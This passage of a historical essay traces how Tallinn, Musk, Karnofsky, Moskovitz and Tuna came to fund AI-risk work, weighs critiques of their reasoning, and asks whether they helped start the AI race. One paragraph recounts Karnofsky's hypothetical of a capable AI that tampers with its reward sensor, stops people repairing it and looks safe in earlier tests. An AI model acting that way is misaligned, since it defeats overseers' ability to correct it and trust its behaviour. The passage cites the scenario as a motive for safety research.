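By early 2015 Karnofsky thought the alignment problem was a real risk, but he was afraid he had reached this conclusion too late to be useful as a new donor. The events that had persuaded him might have persuaded other donors too, and Musk had just promised $10 million.

The worry was reasonable. GiveWell estimated that MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and only a couple of other, newer organisations worked on the subject. Musk's first round of grants would add about $2 million a year. If the two institutes had been the whole field, another $1 million a year would have increased its funding by 50% before his gift but only 25% afterwards. In March 2015 biosecurity was still the team's highest priority among global catastrophic risks, and AI was in a second group with geoengineering and the solar storms that can damage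 power grids.

The grant competition helped settle the question, because it attracted more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. Karnofsky's team then hired Daniel Dewey to survey everyone working on the problem. By 2016 Musk's efforts to reduce AI risk centred on OpenAI, and the team knew of no other private donor on a similar scale.

### The decision of 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He was making a bigger bet on it than on any other cause, mostly in senior staff's time, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. He did not expect to find many large grants to make immediately.

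He based the decision partly on the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, though he was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He wrote that without some chance of it arriving that soon, he would still have funded work on AI but given it a lower priority.

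Karnofsky said he significantly changed his mind during 2015 about how soon such AI might arrive. But in 2011 he had told Tallinn that a 10% chance of human-level AI within two decades didn't sound unreasonable. The two estimates aren't for quite the same thing, but the main difference may be that in 2011 he was accepting someone else's number for the sake of discussion, and by 2016 he had investigated the question and was prepared to act on the answer.

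He had also become more optimistic that research could help, having previously doubted this more than anything else about the cause. One of his examples was based on DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which learns to get the highest score it can. A much more capable system trained the same way might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then stop anyone from repairing the sensor. It might do this only once it was clever enough and had enough access to the outside world, so it could look safe in every earlier test. Researchers could immediately start looking for ways to prevent this, and he thought the work would bring more technically trained people into the field even if the first solutions failed.

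In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others that covers this kind of failure. Amodei and Steinhardt had found Yudkowsky's smiling-faces scenario implausible in 2013, so the views of Karnofsky's advisers seem to have changed in the same direction as his.

Karnofsky still expected AI to do far more good than harm. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions, but he also worried that people might deliberately misuse AI. His view was very different from the one Tallinn had expressed in 2011. Karnofsky also worried that alarming publicity would lead governments to regulate AI too early, which he thought would probably be unhelpful.

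Before the announcement, his team had asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 had agreed. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most had not spent much time thinking about the risks. The team found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most of the researchers with an opinion were broadly supportive. This was Karnofsky's most direct evidence about *q*, and it suggested that *q* was low.

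But a few prominent researchers who the team suspected were highly sceptical had declined to talk. If anyone had a strong counterargument, it was probably one of them. The remaining worries Karnofsky listed included the possibilities that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" and that catastrophic accidents would turn out to be easy to prevent.

A few months later, Karnofsky said it had taken new evidence to change his mind, and he didn't think he had been stubborn or missed an obvious point. That is mostly fair, since before 2014 he had no book reviews to read and no conference to learn from, but he could have questioned AI researchers earlier. He resolved to spend more time on strange but important-sounding ideas, and to require less proof that experts had simply failed to consider them. He still refused to bet on any idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly, which matters because experts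 also ignore many ideas that are wrong.

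## Were the routes independent, and what else could explain them?

The funders heard about AI risk from different people, but nearly everything they heard goes back to one small group of writers. By 2015, Musk, Moskovitz and Tuna were also funding an organisation that Tallinn had helped to found. The funders' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of the danger than if each had discovered it alone.

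| | Tallinn | Musk | Moskovitz and Tuna, through Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First contact** | Between 2007 and early 2009 | 2012 | 2007 for Karnofsky, by spring 2012 for Tuna |
| **Medium** | Yudkowsky's essays, then a long meeting | A talk with Hassabis, investments, then Bostrom's book | Conversations, emails and staff research |
| **Time until first gift** | Two years at most | Two to three years | Eight years for Karnofsky, at least three for Tuna |
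| **What counted as evidence** | An argument in which he could find no mistake | Warnings from people he took seriously, and what he saw of AI companies | For Karnofsky, experts' failure to refute the argument; for the couple, their staff's judgment |
| **Who vouched for it** | Nobody with standing in AI research | Hassabis, Bostrom and the researchers Tegmark brought together | Stuart Russell and others for Karnofsky; Karnofsky's team for the couple |
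| **First gift** | $5,000 | $10 million (pledged) | $1,186,000 |

### Who told whom

Tallinn said on Manifold in 2020 that Musk and Moskovitz became interested "completely independently of me". If he meant that he didn't introduce them to the idea, he was probably right. Hassabis warned Musk, and Karnofsky knew about AI risk two years before Tallinn met Yudkowsky. Karnofsky wrote in his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy that the people he began meeting in 2007 included Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute. They pointed him to Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk and argued that AI was an especially important part of it.

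But Tallinn had a lot to do with the gifts. He had helped found the organisation that received them. He also paid for the Puerto Rico conference, though he may not have thought of that as recruiting a donor. The conference did more to change Karnofsky's mind than six weeks of Tallinn's emails had.

Independence matters because an argument is better supported when three people accept it after checking it separately than when one person checks it and two others trust that person. Suppose a careful reader accepts a sound argument 60% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds should think the argument 75% likely to be sound after one such reader accepts it. That rises to about 96% if three readers accept it separately, but stays at 75% if two of them are only trusting the third.

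The funders fall somewhere between these cases. Tallinn and Karnofsky each examined the argument for themselves, in such different ways that they disagreed for years. Moskovitz and Tuna mostly relied on Karnofsky's team. Musk relied partly on Hassabis but seems to have thought about the subject a good deal afterwards. Even people who examine the same argument separately can make the same mistake if none of them can test one of its premises, such as how quickly an AI could improve itself.

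### One circle of writers

Yudkowsky and Bostrom belonged to the same online discussion group. The Extropy Institute ran it for people who hoped that technology would defeat disease and death, and who wanted superintelligence to help. Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, his New Yorker profile of Bostrom, that Bostrom joined in 1996.

Bostrom didn't simply take the worry from Yudkowsky. In a paper he wrote in the 1990s, he said that superintelligence could be dangerous, but that he expected companies and governments to find it too tempting not to build, even if nobody could guarantee it would be safe. At the time, Yudkowsky was trying to bring it about as fast as possible. They probably influenced each other after that.

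By the time Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, he was using a lot of Yudkowsky's work. The book cites Yudkowsky repeatedly and discusses at length his proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Shulman and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser are among the eleven people Bostrom thanks for especially detailed comments. Bostrom's CV lists two papers written with Shulman and a 2013 paper with Muehlhauser called "Why we need Friendly AI", which takes the term "Friendly AI" from Yudkowsky.

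Karnofsky already knew the argument and noticed the resemblance, but someone who had heard of neither man could easily have mistaken *Superintelligence* for a second opinion.

The source of Hassabis's warning is harder to trace. His co-founder Shane Legg had argued with Yudkowsky about Friendly AI in 2008, and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Institute's conference in 2010. So he had met people who worried about superintelligence at least two years before he talked to Musk. But Good had published the basic idea in 1965, and Hassabis could have thought of the danger himself.

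Shulman appears in more of these stories than almost anyone else, from the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay to Karnofsky's change of mind. Stuart Russell, the expert whose agreement mattered most to Karnofsky, was already advising the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. So he wasn't an outsider, though that doesn't make his opinion less honest or less informed.

The money overlapped less in the early years. Bostrom's institute opened in 2005 with support from James Martin, a technology author and entrepreneur (Thornhill 2016, *Artificial intelligence*, Financial Times). None of the three funders was involved. Tallinn later gave to the institute, but the published total doesn't show whether any of his money arrived in time to support work on *Superintelligence*. Musk's money reached Bostrom only after the book came out.

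### Was it just progress in AI?

Machine learning improved quickly between 2012 and 2015, so the funders might have become worried simply because AI had started to work. Khatchadourian thought recent advances might explain why Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, "struck a nerve". The same advances weakened Karnofsky's argument about tools. By 2016 Bostrom was saying that AI had improved faster over the previous two years than most people expected. When his book came out, the prediction was that a program would need a decade to beat the best human at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in March 2016.

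Attitudes among researchers also changed. Eric Horvitz became president of the main professional association for AI in 2007 and later held a meeting at Asilomar in California to discuss the field's direction. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organise the panel on long-term questions, recalled the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic". By January 2015, Selman was on the programme for the Puerto Rico session about an intelligence explosion.

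Karnofsky came to believe that AI researchers had hardly considered the argument, but some had discussed it years earlier at the Asilomar meeting. Most of them were sceptical. They asked how intelligence could grow without the slow work of learning from experience, and whether software could rewrite itself without breaking. But they concluded that nobody could assess the danger without more technical work, and David McAllester, who led the panel, was unwilling to say that people were 99% certain to be safe for fifty years. So Karnofsky was right that experts had no decisive objection that he had missed, but he somewhat overstated how completely they had ignored the question.

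Progress in machine learning can't explain Tallinn's first gift, in 2009, and most of the advances came after Musk began to worry in 2012. AlphaGo's victory came after Moskovitz and Tuna's first grant. Thousands of AI researchers watched the same progress more closely and were not alarmed. In 2015 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Progress probably made so many people ready to listen in 2014 and 2015, and it helped persuade Karnofsky, but it doesn't explain why these particular donors gave money.

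### Was it their investments?

All three funders invested in AI companies. Tallinn and Musk invested in DeepMind, Musk and Moskovitz invested in Vicarious, and Moskovitz later had a valuable stake in Anthropic. In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman (2023) argued that the movement's concern with the far future reflects the financial interests of its main funders, including their investments in AI.

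An investor in AI could gain from the idea that AI is dangerous, because a technology that might destroy the world also sounds powerful and valuable. Safety research might also reassure the public and make a ban less likely. These incentives could have made it more comfortable to believe that AI is dangerous.

But the dates don't fit the idea that the investments produced the belief. Tallinn made his first donation before DeepMind existed. Moskovitz first invested in Vicarious in 2011, when by his own account he thought the danger was science fiction. If owning part of an AI company made people believe in AI risk, he should have been among the first funders to believe, but he was probably the last. His 2012 investment was also meant to benefit his and Tuna's foundation, so he had less to gain from it personally than most shareholders would.

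Musk's case is less clear, because he began worrying and investing at almost the same time. His attempt to keep DeepMind away from Google shows that he cared who controlled it, but it doesn't rule out that he wanted to own it.

Investing may also have affected the funders by bringing them closer to the work. Tallinn was worried before he invested in DeepMind, but the company seems to have made him more so. He said on Manifold that whenever DeepMind invented something, he found it fascinating and also shortened his estimate of the time left. He stood to profit from these inventions, but he described alarm at how well they worked.

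### Was it their friends, or their taste in ideas?

Karnofsky raised the possibility that he had simply come to like the people who made the argument. In 2016 he wrote that their style had appealed to him from the start. They tried to say exactly why they believed things, used Bayes's rule, and cared more about a good argument than about being polite. He had got to know some of them in New York, and in 2011 he attended the Singularity Summit, where Tallinn spoke.

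For years he treated this attraction as a warning. He suspected that he and they were giving too much weight to arguments in a style they enjoyed, and he tried to become more like people who had achieved something impressive. He expected this to make him lose interest in the community's ideas, but he came to agree with them more. He explained that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about such questions, or had trained themselves to think about something else. This may be true of many machine learning researchers, but it is also a convenient belief for someone whose friends disagree with the experts.

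Friendship still isn't a sufficient explanation. Karnofsky had known Vassar and Shulman for about five years when he published his long case against funding the Singularity Institute. Tallinn had accepted the main point before he met Yudkowsky. Musk quarrelled about AI with Larry Page, a close friend. Personal ties gave these people repeated chances to hear the argument and probably made it easier to take seriously.

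A taste for strange ideas also helped. On Manifold, Tallinn said he was naturally attracted to ideas that sound crazy but would be extremely important if true, such as superintelligent machines in different parts of the universe trading with each other. Musk was already trying to settle Mars when Hassabis warned him about AI. Tallinn had also noticed that physicists were over-represented among people who think about AI safety. He studied physics himself, and Tegmark is a physicist.

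People with this taste look into ideas that others laugh at, which may be why Tallinn kept reading. But the taste doesn't determine what they conclude. Thiel had much the same taste and worried about something else. Tuna, who cared most about global health, doesn't seem to have shared the taste.

### Did an ideology persuade them?

The best-known scholarly critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, think this taste belongs to an ideology they call "TESCREAL", short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are hopes for a future transformed by technology, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why so many people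 want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task.

Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains Gebru and Torres's method and main claims. They studied the writings of leading figures, press investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists and argue that all seven movements share members, discriminatory attitudes, and a belief that technology will bring either paradise or doom. They see the fear of AGI and the dream of AGI as two versions of the same outlook, and think that talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. They include Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz among the wealthy people who subscribe to these ideologies or share their vision of the future.

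The Singularity Institute's early history supports part of this. Gleiberman quotes a 2002 appeal in which the institute told donors that the Singularity was "the most effective means we know" of turning money into good, and suggested that smarter-than-human AI could solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger. Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, told Thornhill in 2016 that it would be "a tragedy" if nobody ever developed it.

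In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agreed that people on both sides of Silicon Valley's arguments about AI share some unusual assumptions. They think that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. But Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. The TESCREAL label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying it will cost lives. In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction within a few decades, which is a factual question.

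The funders' histories mostly support Brennan. Thiel and Tallinn gave to the same institute and shared most of these assumptions, yet they feared nearly opposite things, so the shared assumptions can't explain Tallinn's fear. Moskovitz and Tuna started with iodised salt and malaria nets, and nothing they are known to have said at the time suggests that they wanted to transcend humanity. The origins of an argument also don't show whether it is sound. But Gebru and Torres have a good point about independence, because if several people begin with the same unusual assumptions, their agreement does little to show that the assumptions are true.

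Gleiberman goes further and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She cites a 2002 strategy paper in which James Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, advised the movement to emphasise safety and fairness to win public support. She argues that leading transhumanists then began to warn about the technologies they wanted, and that admitting the dangers in advance protected the project.

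Both enthusiasm and warnings count as evidence for this theory, so it is hard to imagine anything that would count against it. The best candidate is that MIRI now wants AI development to stop, which is hard to square with promoting superintelligence. Some transhumanists may well have followed Hughes's advice, but that explains the funders' gifts only if the funders knew about the plan or were fooled by it. Gleiberman's evidence is about the movement's leaders and doesn't show either.

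### A community that pays for its own arguments

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues focused on how people concerned about AI produce and spread their beliefs, more than on anyone's motives. They studied online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career on the community's advice, and then learn about AI safety from papers posted on its forums.

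Karnofsky's 2016 account fits this description closely. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he resolved to give more weight to arguments that well-informed effective altruists took seriously. He also announced that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund the movement's growth, with his housemate Nick Beckstead leading the work. A donor who takes advice from a community and also funds its growth will hear the same advice from more and more people, whether or not it is right.

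The sums later became large. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) put Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million, and complained that concern about superintelligence was taking priority over democratic governance. Researchers whose salaries depend on such grants have an obvious incentive not to dismiss the risk.

This criticism fits the years after 2015 much better than it fits the first gifts. When Tallinn wrote his $5,000 cheque, the field had very little money to influence anyone with. Almost every academic field also trains its own newcomers and rewards work that its members admire, and this doesn't show that its conclusions are false. Working outside universities also had advantages, because many researchers inside them had been afraid to discuss the subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* takes a fair middle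 position, that researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is regular criticism from people who don't already agree.

### The people who were never persuaded

Most of the evidence about the funders' motives comes from the funders themselves. Tallinn is unsure when he discovered Yudkowsky, and Musk gave one reason when announcing a gift and another when suing OpenAI. Karnofsky was defending his organisation's largest bet when he explained how he came to make it. Tallinn and Musk also have some reason to want to be remembered for seeing the danger early, though Moskovitz has admitted that he did not see it early.

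Records from the time, such as the 2011 emails and Musk's television interview in June 2014, are more reliable. But they mainly show the order of events, which is often not enough to show why they happened.

A larger problem is that this history includes only people who eventually funded the work. Suppose 200 wealthy people heard the argument, and each had a 2% chance of accepting it even if it was wrong. About four would accept it. Each could describe a sensible-sounding path to the belief, and a historian who interviewed only those four would think the argument remarkably persuasive. The same problem affects any explanation based on the funders' characters. They may all have been unusually curious or fond of science fiction, but the people who said no may have been too.

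To find out why the case persuaded the funders, someone would need to compare them with similar people who heard it at about the same time and rejected it. Tallinn spoke to many such people, but there is no public record of what they thought.

Bill Gates is a useful partial comparison. He recommended *Superintelligence*, and at a talk in China he asked about people who dismissed the problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" He sounded about as convinced as Musk, was richer, and already had a foundation. Yet he isn't known to have made a comparable gift for work on AI risk in those years. His existing commitments to global health may have come first, or he may have thought other people would fund the work. Or perhaps nobody called him at the right moment with a conference, a list of researchers and a budget, as Tegmark did with Musk.

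## Did the way each funder was persuaded shape what they funded?

The way Moskovitz and Tuna were persuaded clearly shaped what they funded, because both have said that advisers they trusted led them to fund work on AI. For Tallinn and Musk, the link is plausible but hard to prove, since what each funded also fits habits he had before he worried about AI. All four have also put money into companies that build AI, and critics say this helped start the race they feared.

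### Tallinn's many bets

Tallinn gives some probability to any argument he can't find a mistake in, and he has funded people in much the same way. In 2018 he said his strategy was to encourage variety among the groups working on existential risk. By then the groups had so many theories of what might go wrong that he had paid for a project in Berkeley to reconcile them.

He also wanted help giving away more money, and since 2019 much of it has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In each round, a panel of recommenders estimates how much good another dollar would do at each organisation. The first dollars usually do more good than later ones. Suppose a recommender has $150,000 to divide between two organisations. She thinks a dollar to the first is worth 10 points at the start, falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and a dollar to the second is worth 6 points at the start, falling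 steadily to zero at $300,000. She should give $100,000 to the first and $50,000 to the second, because another dollar would then be worth 5 points at either. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the final amounts reflect numbers from both the recommenders and Tallinn.

The fund has grown a great deal. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total for each round up to 2024, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the expected total for 2025:

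| Year | Total, in millions |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0 |
| 2020 | $5.4 |
| 2021 | $19.4 |
| 2022 | $18.1 |
| 2023 | $42.3 |
| 2024 | $24.0 |
| 2025 | $34.9 |

These add up to about $146 million, though other donors joined some of the rounds. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

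Tallinn also gives outside the fund. In 2020 he promised to give each year at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. For 2024 that came to $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants that year. His three main recipients had received only about $1.1 million from him in the nine years to 2018.

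But Tallinn no longer checks every argument himself. Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, and the fund describes its software as a way for philanthropists to delegate their deliberations to trusted advisers. This is closer to how Tuna gives than to how Tallinn first gave. He may also have learned from investing to spread his money, since he has backed more than 100 startups. His willingness to fund rival theories fits the way he was persuaded, but there is no direct evidence that one led to the other.

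Tallinn has sometimes backed a particular idea. In 2024 the fund held a special $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are features built into AI chips that could enforce limits on how people use the chips. By then he had come to think that limiting computing power was the best thing governments could do about AI.

### "Money that doesn't care"

In 2018 Tallinn said he supported nonprofits almost exclusively. His reason came from computer science, where a system built to pursue two goals at once won't do as well as possible at either. He thought an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world would have to trade one off against the other.

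Three years later Tallinn led the first investment round of Anthropic, a company that wanted both. Its founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, had left OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard they had left. Anthropic announced in 2021 that it had raised $124 million, and the EA Forum lists Moskovitz among the other investors.

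Tallinn had already invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". When a company raises a fixed amount, careful investors leave less room for careless ones and may get a say in how the company is run. He didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board, but he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy.

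A careful investor can take a careless investor's place only if the company could have raised the money anyway. If it couldn't, his investment makes the company bigger than it would have been. Even when he keeps a careless investor out, that investor still has the money and can give it to a competitor. Tallinn saw part of this problem when he backed Anthropic. He was glad to have a company that focused on safety, but he also thought, "this is proliferation".

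By the spring of 2023, Tallinn had decided the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and he was disappointed that neither Anthropic nor the other AI companies he had funded signed it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other developer he had seen, but he told Semafor that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

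In December 2026 he went further and told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people lost control of AI. He said that AI was helping to build more AI and "That process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He was now describing recursive self-improvement, the idea that had first persuaded him, as something already happening. So his original fear seems to have shaped what he asks governments to do, perhaps more clearly than it shaped his grants.

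### Musk and control

In January 2015, Musk pledged $10 million for researchers he didn't manage. By the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI, where he could influence the work himself. He told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI began as a nonprofit because he was concerned about safety and didn't want only companies like Google to control AI. That fits his attempt in 2013 to keep DeepMind away from Google.

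When OpenAI launched, it said Musk had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion. In 2023 he wrote that he had donated $100 million. Under cross-examination on April 29, 2026, he testified that "in strict monetary terms" he had contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. Even the lowest figure is almost four times what he pledged for research grants.

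Musk said he gave less than planned because he stopped trusting OpenAI's other founders. In 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit subsidiary to raise enough money to compete with Google. One plan would have given Musk a majority stake and four seats on a board of twelve, with one seat each for Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk quickly as new investors arrived. The others had concerns about giving him so much power, and the group did not adopt the plan. Musk left the board in 2018 and founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

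Musk ran xAI for profit, which was awkward for his case. He told the jury that the people building human-level AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", Axios reported. Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem. He said he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. Donors to a charity could fairly make that complaint, but it is separate from the safety risk he acknowledged at xAI.

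OpenAI answered that Musk had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to control it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports that Savitt confronted him with emails he had written supporting a for-profit structure and a takeover by Tesla. OpenAI also said the lawsuit was meant to hurt a competitor of xAI. Outside the courtroom, xAI's record hasn't helped Musk's claim to be the careful one, because its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and made sexual images of people without their consent.

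Musk also said, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe". Thiel had assumed much the same in 2007, but Bostrom disputed this in his book. Musk's companies therefore make more sense as a response to his earlier fear about who would own AI.

The trial didn't settle what Musk's motives were. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jurors therefore never had to consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved improperly by hiring away its employees to create a rival, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Fortune's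 *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact.

Musk's distrust of Google is a good explanation for why he wanted another AI company to exist, but it doesn't fully explain why he wanted to run it. He had already started companies to work on energy and space travel, and he might well have started one for AI no matter how he had come to worry about it.

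### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, about 25 times what it had added to Musk's grants in 2015. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about AI research and be better placed to promote its own priorities.

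Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. An outsider would have had trouble telling whether his view of OpenAI was based on the organization or on his opinion of his friends, though these ties don't show that the grant was a bad idea.

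He had changed his mind about AI risk largely by learning what AI researchers thought, so he unsurprisingly valued a place among them. But someone persuaded by Yudkowsky's essays could also have wanted a seat on OpenAI's board. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research there and met regularly with Amodei and others, although he ultimately gave OpenAI nothing.

There is much better evidence that delegation led Moskovitz and Tuna to AI in the first place. When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, Moskovitz commented on his announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024). He wrote that his and Tuna's giving would have looked "very different" without Karnofsky, particularly in areas such as AI and farm animal welfare, which other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. Tuna told Stanford PACS much the same.

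Delegating also helps explain why the programme lasted, because the staff could keep building the field while the couple's own concern was still growing. The programme now mainly aims to learn what the most advanced systems can do, develop technical and political safeguards, and train people for jobs in AI safety and governance.

Moskovitz and Tuna kept funding the causes they had started with after they took up AI. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommends. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. If AlgorithmWatch's estimate of $336 million for alignment research is right, that research has received the equivalent of about 7% of this total, although grants for policy and training would raise that share. Tallinn, who had accepted one argument about one danger, has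 concentrated much more heavily on existential risk.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to show that it wanted to advise many donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, made the decision. In 2014 he had been less keen on AI as a cause than Karnofsky. The organization directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, so other wealthy people can now rely on its staff as those two did.

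Karnofsky no longer works there, having moved first to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and then in 2025 to Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. In 2024 he had acknowledged "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", because her shares gave him a financial interest in the company. He also said that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development.

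### Did they help start the race?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now make the strongest AI models available to the public. These funders gave or invested money in all three, or in a company that one of them bought:

| Company | Early money | What the funders wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 | Tallinn invested and joined the board; Musk invested $5 million | To keep out careless investors (Tallinn); to keep watch (Musk) |
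| OpenAI | $38 million from Musk; a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy | A rival to Google (Musk); influence over safety (Open Philanthropy) |
| Anthropic | Tallinn led a $124 million round that Moskovitz joined | A developer that took safety more seriously (Tallinn) |

The objection is that fear of AI kept producing new AI companies. Musk helped create OpenAI because he didn't trust Google, and some of OpenAI's staff then created Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI. Each company's founders hoped to be more careful than the company they distrusted, but they also gave it another competitor to keep up with.

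Talented people also joined the companies because they were concerned about safety. Amodei had been advising Karnofsky about AI risk since 2011, and Semafor reports that at OpenAI he became a key figure in developing the language models that led to ChatGPT. The 2015 research grants are a much weaker example, because most of them had little to do with the methods that later made AI capable.

Karnofsky gave the fullest reply in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He rejected the idea that AI companies all want to slow down and are racing only because the others are. He thought many of them didn't believe in the danger or didn't care about it, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies.

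He argued that a leading company can do things that a charity can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, try out rules that governments could later impose on everyone, and learn from its own models what advanced AI can do. There is some evidence of this influence. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, based partly on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that a limit on this measure alone would push companies towards a later stage of training that may be riskier. People at both companies are therefore at least debating how to limit AI, though they may not adopt any limits.

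In his reply, Karnofsky also conceded that some people work on making AI more capable because they care about safety, and that AI would advance more slowly without them. He said he would prefer slower progress, other things being equal, but thought that losing these people would do more harm than good. So he and his critics partly agree that the safety movement sped up AI. They disagree about how much, and about whether the research and influence it gained were worth the lost time, and nobody has measured either one.

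His argument is also much stronger for 2025 than for 2010. By 2025 several very rich companies were competing, and most of them would have carried on without Anthropic. DeepMind started when few investors took human-level AI seriously, so early money from Thiel, Tallinn and Musk may have been important to its survival. Google had its own AI researchers and might have reached the same point later without buying DeepMind, but a delay of even a few years would have mattered to people who thought the alignment problem needed more time.

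Influence bought early also becomes diluted. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) covers Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026. Tallinn's 2021 round was worth about 0.15% of that $81 billion. Even if he kept careless money out of Anthropic at the start, he could no longer do so by the end of 2026, when anyone with a brokerage account could buy its shares.

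Some critics make almost the opposite complaint, that warnings about AI are advertising and that the biggest companies want rules to protect their lead. Tallinn's proposal to stop training could help an established company in one way, since he said people could keep using current models. But investors value Anthropic partly for its future models, which a halt would prevent it from building. Tallinn also told the BBC that the Trump administration took a step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.
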